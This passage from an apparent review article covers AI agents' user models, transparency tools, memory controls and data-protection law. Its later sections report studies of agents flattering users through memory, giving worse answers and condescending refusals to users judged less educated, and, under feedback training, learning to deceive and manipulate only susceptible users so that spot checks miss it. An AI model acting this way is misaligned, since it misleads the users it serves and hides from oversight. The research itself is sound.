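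A user who corrects the profile or the field can see the new text, but that text is only one input to the agent's decision. If the agent reads "eats everything" in the profile and finds 60 meatless orders in its search results, the language model may act on either. Developers could mark the user's own statement as final, or delete the conclusions that the agent drew from the old information. The second option requires a record of what each conclusion was based on, like the justifications that Grundy kept in 1979.

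Even a correction that works everywhere leaves Friday's booking in place, because nothing in the profile causes the agent to reconsider decisions it has already carried out. If the agent kept a log of the beliefs behind each action, it could find the bookings that depended on the old diet information and offer to change any that are upcoming. Without such a log, the user has to remember which bookings are affected.

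### A dashboard for a chatbot's hidden beliefs

In the table's last row, the user has nothing to edit. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether users could be given something to edit. Its system, TalkTuner, put a panel beside the chat window of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The panel showed estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which probes read from the model's internal activity, with a confidence percentage for each. At the start of a chat, every attribute was shown as "unknown".

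Users could also change the readings. Clicking an arrow pinned "male" at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot rewrote its answer to match. The researchers trained a second set of probes for making these changes, because the probes that read an attribute best were not the best at changing it. They tested both sets on 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For gender, GPT-4 saw one answer written for a man and one for a woman and had to tell which was which. It succeeded on 28 of the 30 questions with the second set and on 24 with the first.

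The user study had 19 participants, 11 women and 8 men, most of them students or researchers. Each asked the chatbot for an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a trip itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the panel without controls for another, and the panel with controls for the third. The researchers compared the readings with participants' self-reported age, gender and education. They did not ask about wealth, so the study did not measure the accuracy of that reading.

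After six turns of conversation, the readings were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, including the early ones when the system had little information, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. With so few participants, the size of the gap is uncertain. If it holds more widely, women would have to make more corrections to get the same service. One woman said she felt slightly offended at not being understood.

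Some wrong readings still helped explain the chatbot's answers. One man asked about outfits and kept getting dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases, which are the reason to show users a reading even when it is often wrong about them.

The controls also exposed behavior that participants could not otherwise have noticed. When the same man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and then moved his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after they set the status to low. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses. Three said they got more detailed answers with their gender set to male. Another participant, a woman who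 also got better answers that way, was sad that the settings that produced them did not match who she was.

Participants wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to control it (6.0). Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its inferences about them were correct, but discovering stereotypes often reduced that trust. Five were uncomfortable seeing the inferences at all. One said a poor user might dislike having to mark their own status as low to correct the user model.

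These results show that people like such a panel, at least when they are highly educated and mostly work in science or technology. The researchers did not grade the outfits and itineraries, so it is unknown whether the controls improved them. They also assumed that each attribute could be changed independently of the rest. In Holmov and colleagues' later experiment with user vectors, edits to one attribute often changed others, which makes this assumption doubtful. Someone who pinned their income might also alter the chatbot's estimate of their education, and TalkTuner would show this only if its readings reflected the change.

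In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) compare 11 tools for looking inside neural networks. Only three, including TalkTuner, are meant for ordinary users. They propose a more ambitious tool called Latent Mirror. In their example, a user asks why an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks. Latent Mirror searches the user's history and the model's internal activity, and suggests that the assistant has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user mentioned once. The user can then suppress that assumption and compare the answers with and without it.

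Latent Mirror is so far only a design. Its comparison step would let the user check whether a suspected belief made a difference, which a readout alone cannot show. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the methods it would rely on are not yet dependable. They also warn that a tool that could display everything an assistant has inferred about someone would be just as useful to an advertiser.

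### How people react to inferences about themselves

TalkTuner covered four attributes, but an assistant's written conclusions can concern anything a user has mentioned. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users the conclusions a language model drew from their own chats. They adapted General User Models, the system that builds statements about a user from screenshots, to work on exported conversations. Each conclusion came with a confidence rating and a link to the messages behind it. Each participant chose six conclusions that stood out, and the software added six that it rated most sensitive. One person had only eleven in total, so the study collected ratings of 215 conclusions.

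On average, people were fairly comfortable with the inferences (4.0 out of 5) and more curious than upset. One compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People were least comfortable with inferences they rated as both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. When an inference surprised people, they objected more to how the system could have known it than to what it knew.

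Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but they considered 23 of these 166 accurate inferences not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Other inferences were wrong. In one case, the system took a job description that someone had pasted in as a description of that person. In another, it treated a single request as a habit. The person who had made that request wished they could reply, "I only asked you one time", which is much the same complaint as the dinner agent's user has about the falafel.

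Comfort also depended on who would use an inference.

| Who would use it, and for what | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve later chats | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

The bottom row comes closest to a personal agent that books through outside services, and it has the lowest scores. Participants who understood the scenario wanted to approve each action. But the idea was too abstract for about half of the participants to distinguish from advertising, and one asked mid-survey what a third-party tool was. People might judge an agent they had chosen themselves more like they judged the platform. The low scores are better evidence about passing "vegetarian" to unknown companies than about an agent that uses it to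 pick a restaurant.

Monteiro and colleagues found that people wanted different controls for different problems. They wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, but for true ones they considered private, it was often enough to restrict who could use them. They wanted inferences from a passing task to expire, and some wanted to give permission before anything left the platform. The researchers suggest that the assistant should also show users the evidence for a new inference and let them accept or reject it before using it. For the dinner agent, "vegetarian" needs correcting, whereas "the contract with Friday's client is in trouble" should probably expire after the dinner and never reach the restaurant.

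The study has two main limits. The researchers' software made the inferences, so they show what a system could infer from the chats, not what ChatGPT had inferred. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI, and the study let them keep every inference private. They might have felt less curious if they had found an agent with access to their email using the same inferences.

Less experienced users may not know there is anything to look for. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about the memory of assistants such as ChatGPT. Some thought an assistant remembered things only within one chat. Others believed it added their conversations to the model's training data, which would make them permanent and perhaps visible to strangers. Several said they had no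 idea how the memory worked, and one AI researcher had never used the feature.

Such mental models affect what people do. Someone who thinks the assistant forgets everything when a chat ends may reveal more than they otherwise would, and has no reason to open a memory page. One participant had switched memory on but never looked at the page for managing it, and noted that the assistant showed when it updated its memory but not which memories it had used. Another could delete memories but doubted that the company removed them from its database. Like the participants in the later study, some wanted to see and delete what the system had inferred, and one also wanted to see the system's confidence in those inferences.

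Zhang and colleagues propose that new memories should wait for the user's approval, and that the assistant should ask when new information contradicts an old memory. They also recognize that too many choices tire people out. An agent could limit this by asking only about inferences that would change a decision. For example, it would ask about the user's diet before booking a restaurant, but would wait to check a guess about their taste in films until it affected a decision.

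### What today's assistants let users change

The major assistants now have pages where users can read and delete stored memories. The table compares what else they offer and how far it extends to the agent's conclusions.

| Assistant | What the user can see | What the user can change | Conclusions the user may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A memory summary, saved memories, and sources below some answers | Correct the summary, delete items, mark a source as not relevant | Details that the summary omits |
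| Gemini | Facts the user asked it to save and, for some users, a memory summary | Edit or delete both | What it infers from email while writing one answer |
| Claude | Memories saved by topic | Delete them | What it infers during a chat but doesn't save |
| OpenClaw | Every memory file | Edit any line | What the language model infers while reading the files |

ChatGPT's controls are the most elaborate. When personal context has influenced an answer, ChatGPT may list sources such as a past chat or an email below it. If the dinner agent worked this way, its user could open the lunch receipts that led to the vegetarian restaurant and mark them as not relevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. ChatGPT's memory summary is also incomplete, partly because some information comes from sources that are not displayed individually. Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds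 a profile of you on its own*, pointed out this gap in June and noted that the profile includes things the user never typed.

A user who wants to remove information about their diet from ChatGPT has to check the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Even if they clear everything else, ChatGPT can still read their delivery receipts if Gmail remains connected. Turning memory off and on again does not solve this, because ChatGPT may build new memories from the remaining chats. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

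The summary includes a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces later references to a piece of information without deleting its source. This suits a painful event the user doesn't want to hear about, but works poorly for a false belief. If an agent that wrongly believed the user was vegetarian stopped mentioning the diet but kept booking vegetarian restaurants, the user would lose the only sign of the mistake.

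Gemini's users had for some time been able to edit facts that they had asked it to save, such as Google's example "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Gemini could draw a wrong inference even from this plain instruction, because the user may eat meat and cook for a vegetarian partner. In November 2026, Google began to offer a summary of what Gemini remembers, which users can read, correct and delete. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that the summary is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan. It also worked on a free account outside the country in a browser, but not in the mobile app.

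These products increasingly show conclusions as well as records, and a user who finds "vegetarian" in a summary can correct it. TalkTuner let users read and change the language model's internal activity, but none of these products does. They also show the user model separately from the decisions it affects, although ChatGPT's sources are a partial exception. A user who corrects a sentence on a settings page can't see there which bookings will change as a result.

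### The right to see and correct the belief

European law lets users demand some information that no settings page offers. In 2001, Kay supported her case for scrutability by citing the 1995 European data protection directive, which entitled people to their data in an intelligible form, along with "any available information as to their source". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, strengthens this right in Article 15. A person can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, the purposes it serves, who receives it and where it came from if they did not provide it themselves. The company normally has a month to answer.

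An inferred diet is personal data in this sense. In its 2017 Nowak judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that the term covers opinions and assessments about a person, including an examiner's comments on an exam. If a company stores "vegetarian, 0.8" under a user's name, the user can therefore ask for it, whether or not it appears in the product's summary. This makes an access request the best available way to check whether a memory page is complete.

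The right is harder to apply to beliefs that nobody wrote down. If Gemini infers a diet from receipts while composing one answer, there may be no record of the inference to copy a minute later. If a developer has trained a model on someone's messages, its beliefs about that person are spread across its weights. Huang and colleagues argue that tools for reading a model's internal activity should respect the rights of access, correction, erasure and portability, but they doubt that current privacy policies are adequate for such data. A company can hardly be expected to disclose a belief it cannot read, but this excuse will weaken as decoders improve.

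Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. This right clearly applies if a profile lists a user who eats meat as "vegetarian". If the entry is "probably vegetarian, 0.8, based on lunch orders", the company could reply that it is an accurate record of an estimate. The Nowak judgment gives this reply some support, because it ties accuracy to the purpose of the data. A wrong answer on an exam is not an error in the exam's records, since the exam exists to show what the candidate knew. But a dinner agent stores the user's diet in order to choose meals, and for that purpose the estimate is wrong. Article 16 also lets people complete their data with a statement of their own, so the user could at least add that they order falafel because they like the restaurant.

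Neither right covers the agent's next decision. A company that corrects its record has complied, even if the language model infers again from the next lunch order that the user is vegetarian. The user could ask for another correction each time this happens.

All this assumes that a company holds the data. The GDPR does not apply to a private person's purely personal activities, so someone who runs OpenClaw at home for their own errands has nobody to send a request to, except the company that supplies the language model. They can, however, open the file that holds the agent's notes on them. The exemption does not cover work, such as a dinner with a client. If the agent keeps notes on what the client likes to eat, the client may have a right to see them, and the user or their employer would have to answer the request.

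### When the law requires an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about a person that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found that the customer's finances were too weak.

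The Court ruled that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company regarded some of the information as a trade secret, it had to give that information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

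This is close to the explanation a user of the dinner agent needs. "If I had thought you ate meat, I would have booked the grill" shows how different data would have changed the result. The word "actually" also makes the requirement stricter. An explanation that cites good reviews, when the agent chose the restaurant because of the user's diet, would not describe the principles it applied. A company would have to know what produced the decision, and it cannot reliably find out by asking the language model.

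The dinner booking probably triggers no such duty. The agent decides without a human, but an evening at the wrong restaurant is very unlike the examples in the GDPR's preamble, refusals of credit and automated hiring. The phone contract was cheap too, so a small sum alone doesn't rule out the duty. But the phone company refused the customer a contract, while the dinner agent acts on the user's instructions and the user can usually cancel. A lawyer might argue that a non-refundable deposit has a legal effect because it binds the user to a payment. Even then, the GDPR allows automated decisions to which a person has explicitly consented, though the company must let them contest the result and have a human review it.

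Testing each decision separately can miss their combined effect. A false belief about someone's income could affect every hotel, flat and purchase that an agent suggests over several years, yet each suggestion might be too minor for Article 22 to apply. The user's better option is to request access to the belief under Article 15, which gives them the data without requiring them to show that it did any harm.

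Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not restaurant bookings.

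Article 86 places the duty to explain on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. It was written for people affected by somebody else's system, so it fits personal agents badly. For a private dinner, the user is not a deployer. For a dinner with a client, the deployer might be the user or the user's employer, so the user would be asking themselves or their employer to explain what the agent did.

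Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself, but Article 86 depends on that classification.

### California's rule on inferences

California's privacy law is more explicit about inferences than the GDPR. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics or behavior. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business for their data are generally entitled to these inferences, even if the business produced them internally. A large company that stored "vegetarian, 0.8" would therefore find it hard to justify withholding the entry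 from the user on the grounds that it had generated the number itself.

The law also gives consumers a right to correct inaccurate information. Its right to deletion is narrower, because it covers only information a business has collected from the consumer. A user could have the lunch orders deleted, but it is less clear that the business would have to delete the conclusion it drew from them.

California's threshold for requiring explanations is similar to Europe's. Under rules that businesses must follow from January 2027, people are entitled to information about automated decisions on matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Restaurant choices are not listed. In both places, a user who wants to know why the agent chose Friday's restaurant can demand to see the agent's stored belief about them, but probably not an explanation of how the agent used it.

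## Harms from acting on a user model that nobody can check

Most of what an agent believes about its user will go unchecked, because few people will send a company a legal request over something as minor as a dinner booking. If a belief is false, the agent's own choices can make it look true. Accurate beliefs can also do harm, because an agent that knows what its user thinks can tell them what they want to hear.

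### A false belief that confirms itself

Suppose the dinner agent's user eats meat. The agent estimates an 80% chance that they are vegetarian, so it offers only vegetarian restaurants. The user usually accepts, because the restaurants are pleasant and looking for another takes effort. If the agent counts each acceptance as evidence of a vegetarian diet, its estimate rises even though it never offered a restaurant that serves meat.

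Bayes' rule shows how much an acceptance should count:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a vegetarian accepts / chance that a meat eater accepts)

A confidence of 0.8 that the user is vegetarian means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose vegetarians accept 90% of the agent's offers of a vegetarian restaurant and meat eaters accept 80%. Each acceptance should then multiply the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each refusal should halve them (0.1/0.2). But suppose the agent replaces the 80% with a figure it learned from people's free choices, in which meat eaters pick a vegetarian restaurant 45% of the time. It then doubles the odds with every acceptance and divides them by 5.5 with every refusal.

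| After five offers | Confidence if the agent uses 45% | Confidence if it uses 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All five accepted | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Four accepted, one refused | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Meat eaters refuse one offer in five on average, so the second row is the typical result for this user. Even with that result, the mistaken agent becomes more confident. After five acceptances, it would also stop checking, because its expected loss from a wrong non-refundable booking would be 0.008 × 45, or about 0.4, which is less than the loss of 2 from asking a question.

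Real acceptances are weak evidence that an agent's belief about the user is correct. Zheng and colleagues found that 61% of correct recommendations and 39% of wrong ones were accepted when the assistant asked no questions. At those rates, one acceptance should multiply the odds that the belief is correct by 1.6, which raises a confidence of 0.8 to 0.86. The wrong recommendations in the study broke a firm requirement. A vegetarian restaurant breaks no such requirement for someone who eats everything, so accepting one is even weaker evidence that the person is vegetarian. The study did not follow any belief over time, so it can't show how quickly real agents go wrong in this way.

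The agent can test its belief that the user is vegetarian by offering the grill alongside the vegetarian restaurant. Suppose a vegetarian would choose the grill 2% of the time and a meat eater 55%. If the user chose the grill, the agent's confidence in its belief would fall from 0.8 to 0.13. If they chose the vegetarian restaurant, it would rise to 0.90, slightly higher than after five acceptances counted correctly. The agent should also mark the bookings it chose itself, because otherwise their receipts will look like the user's own choices when it next searches the records. OpenClaw's origin labels, which mark notes from the agent's own work, could serve this purpose.

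### Sycophancy fed by memory

An agent can flatter its user more precisely if it remembers what they believe. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for the unwanted effects of long-term memory, distinguishes three kinds of stored information that can lead to sycophancy: strong opinions, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. The test questions don't pressure the model to agree, but it may still repeat the stored view. If the dinner agent had stored that its user was a wine expert, it might accept a poor choice of wine for the client without comment.

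Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that a language model had written from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

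| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of the difference.

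*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users and measured how often the models agreed with claims that called for correction or doubt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about unrelated science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so the length of the context did not cause the increase. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no context.

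Every model became more agreeable when given the profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The agent's role may also matter. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that the effect of personalisation on a model's independence from its user depends on the model's role.

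The largest effects came from commercial memory systems. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception and later asked about the same subject. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer.

| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
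|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, so the resistance that Opus 4.6 showed to a short profile may not extend to Sonnet 4.6 or to other forms of memory. Some of the increase could come from misunderstanding rather than flattery, since a model that reads about a user's moral views just before a moral question might assume that the user wants an answer by those standards. That explanation does not work for the science questions, where the effect was much smaller.

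Bensal and colleagues traced most of the problem to what the systems stored. Mem0 tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. Its sycophancy rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's misconception (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%), but fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction. This kind of memory pulls models toward the user's view just as strongly when that view is correct. When the stored belief was right, Mem0 led models to fix 87% of the moral questions they had first answered wrongly.

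Three remedies reduced Mem0's sycophancy on moral questions, which was 41.0% without them. Warning that memories might contain misconceptions cut it to 26.5% but slightly reduced accuracy on a separate recall test. Including the assistant's side of the conversation cut it to 20.3%. Replacing the stored snippets with a summary of both sides worked best, cutting it to 12.8% and improving recall from 73.6% to 75.7%. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse over months of use. On these results, the dinner agent should store "said the wine would suit fish, but the assistant disagreed" rather than only the first half.

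Models without any memory also give way to users. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models on engineering problems where a student wrongly objected to a correct solution. Commercial models rejected the correct solution in 12.4% of cases where they had already solved the problem themselves. Among them, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave way most often (25.5%) and Gemini 4 Argon least often (1.6%). Open-weight models gave way in 34.6% of such cases. An agent that stored the student's objection as a fact would start the next session with the same mistake.

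Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, measured how sycophantic agreement affects people. They asked 24 students with little machine learning experience to repair two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. A separate language model inferred the students' misconceptions from their messages and passed these to both chatbots, so both had the same user model. One chatbot was also instructed to be sycophantic, while the other had no such instructions and tended to correct the students.

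Students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and the best achievable one with the ordinary chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic chatbot, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Yet 71% of them noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic on purpose, so the study shows how much harm sycophancy can do but not how often it happens. It also shows that an agent can use knowledge of a user's misconceptions to correct them just as well as to repeat them.

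*When Personalization Misleads* reports a simulation in which small language models played the part of people learning facts from a larger model. Those with a personalized teacher were 10.5% less accurate on average than those with an ordinary teacher.

### Worse service for people judged less able

An agent may also help some people less because of what it infers about them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "quality-of-service harms" for differences in how useful a model is to different social groups. If the dinner agent inferred from its user's messages that the user had little education, it might leave out the cancellation terms to keep its answer simple, and the user would not know that other people received them.

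Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran an early test of this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short user biography before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native English speakers, with the largest drop for users who were both. On school science questions, the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's was not significant.

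Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated people. Claude refused to answer questions about nuclear power, anatomy and other subjects for less educated people from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for others. Many of the biographies were caricatures written by a language model, which may have exaggerated the effects. But memory features now add similar descriptions of real users to their questions.

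Newer studies suggest that the problem persists in a different form. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stating an identity and sounding like a member of a group, using more than 24,000 responses from two small open models. When users said they were Black, the models refused more often. When the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to a reference text, but they were also less filtered and more negative, especially about politics and religion. The study did not vary education, so it does not directly repeat the earlier test, but it shows that the same group can get better or worse service depending on how the model learns about them. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also gives reason to doubt earlier findings of bias, because most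 of them rely on a single kind of cue.

Many models still give worse answers when the user's English is weaker. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests for help with writing into English of varying fluency, then tested 34 open-weight models on 5,000 of the translations. They rated aspects of each request, such as its organization and vocabulary, from 1 to 4. Each additional point on one of these aspects raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. If the effect is linear, moving from the worst to the best organization or vocabulary would raise it by 0.12 to 0.42 points. Weak organization and limited vocabulary carried over into the answers, but spelling mistakes mostly did not. A model could produce this effect without estimating the user's ability, simply by continuing in the style of the request.

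*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which studied agents that helped people with shopping tasks, found the largest gap. The agent succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. The result doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood some people or made less effort for them. None of these newer studies repeats the 2024 biography experiment with today's leading models, so it is unclear whether those models still give less accurate answers to people they take to be uneducated.

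Developers can test for this harm the way they would test an explanation, by changing one fact about the user and comparing the answers. For most questions the content should not change. Fang and colleagues asked people whether stored facts such as a user's education were relevant to the questions in their benchmark, and people said no in 87% of cases. An agent could therefore use a remedy from Cahyono's experiments and decide the content of its answer before it consults the user model. Someone with less schooling would then still get the cancellation terms, though perhaps in simpler sentences.

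### Learning whom to manipulate

Training can give a language model a reason to treat susceptible people differently. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a user approves of its reply. An honest reply wins approval from 60% of users. A manipulative one wins approval from 90% of susceptible users but only 10% of everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, the model's average approval depends on whom it manipulates:

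| Whom the model manipulates | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 60.0% |
| Everybody | 11.6% |
| Only susceptible users | 60.6% |

An agent that manipulates every user would earn far less reward than an honest one, but an agent that manipulates only the 2% of users on whom it works would earn slightly more. An accurate user model makes this possible by letting the agent recognize those users.

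Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as emotional support and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users, for example by telling them that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the others.

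Ordinary testing could easily miss this manipulation. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will find two with susceptible users on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none (0.98<sup>100</sup>). Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful replies. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can teach a model to manipulate users, but not whether commercial agents do so.

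A public example of the underlying pressure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The model flattered people in general, and Bo and colleagues give no indication that it singled out susceptible users.

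Later research suggests that automated judges also push models toward agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings and found that people preferred the more agreeable of two replies only slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with a language model as the judge, using scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

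The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. Values chosen at random had mixed effects. A developer can therefore train a model to be agreeable by accident, even without collecting thumbs-up ratings from users.

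The same researchers found that current models respond to how receptive a user seems. When given no user profile, the 14 models they tested agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. This is far milder than the manipulation in the 2024 experiment, and a model may have good reasons to soften its replies to a defensive person. But it means that models are less likely to correct the users who are least likely to question a mistaken belief themselves.

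Developers could report results for different kinds of users instead of averages, and include simulated susceptible users in their tests. They could also reward outcomes that a user's mood does not affect. For example, an agent rewarded only when the restaurant confirms the table would get no reward for lying about a failed booking.

### What outsiders can learn from an agent's choices

An agent can reveal its beliefs about a user to other people without stating them. For example, a caterer who receives only meatless orders from an agent can guess that its user doesn't eat meat. Li and colleagues, who define a user model by its role in decisions, studied how much an outsider could learn this way. The outsider is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or a service provider. They can only send ordinary requests and observe the agent's replies and visible actions.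 They have no access to the user's account or the agent's memory or software, and may not ask the agent what it knows about the user. For the dinner agent, the outsider could be the restaurant or the client's own assistant.

The researchers scored each method by comparing its guesses about the user with the contents of the agent's user model. Wrong guesses and missed facts lower the score, and a perfect score is 1. Their method scored 0.619 across four benchmarks and three memory systems, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. On three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0, it scored 0.500 against 0.180, with no more than three requests per user.

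The commercial test used only 20 facts per service, all about invented users. The researchers included only facts they knew the service had kept, so the score does not measure what share of a person's whole history would leak. On Google's service, the margins of error of the new and earlier methods overlapped. The results still undermine the common assumption that an agent protects its user's privacy if it keeps its records secret. The earlier methods mostly tried to extract stored text and did badly when they could not reach it, but the agent's choices remained visible throughout.

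Li and colleagues also tested three defenses. The table shows the average score the outsider still achieved and how well the agent performed its personalized tasks on each benchmark. The fourth benchmark, LoCoMo, consists of questions about long conversations.

| Defense | Outsider's score | PersonaMem-v2 | PersonaLens | ETAPP | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether each reply discloses something inappropriate | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
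| Consider how the requester could use each reply | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Limit choices that would differ without the user model | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Without a defense, the outsider would have scored about 0.49. The first two defenses examine replies one at a time, so they can miss a revealing pattern across a series of individually harmless replies. The third protected the user best, but the agent performed worse with it than with the second on all four benchmarks. No setting of the third defense both stopped the leak and kept the agent as useful as before. This is hard to avoid, because choices that suit the user also reveal information about them. For example, an agent that never let the user's diet affect a booking would reveal nothing about that diet, but it would not help a vegetarian find suitable food.

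The agent can still be selective about when it personalizes. A restaurant needs to know about the user's diet to serve a suitable meal, so the user benefits from that disclosure. If a client's assistant asks for general suggestions about where to meet, the agent could propose places near both offices without drawing on the user's tastes. Personalized requests can reveal the agent's false beliefs as well as its true ones, so a restaurant could work out that the agent wrongly considers its user vegetarian before the user does.

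### Would a fully informed user approve?

The same knowledge of a user can support good and bad behavior, so developers need a way to tell the two apart. Choi and colleagues at Transluce suggest that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. They propose this rule of thumb because training rewards a model for pleasing people, which it can do by serving them well or by exploiting their mistakes.

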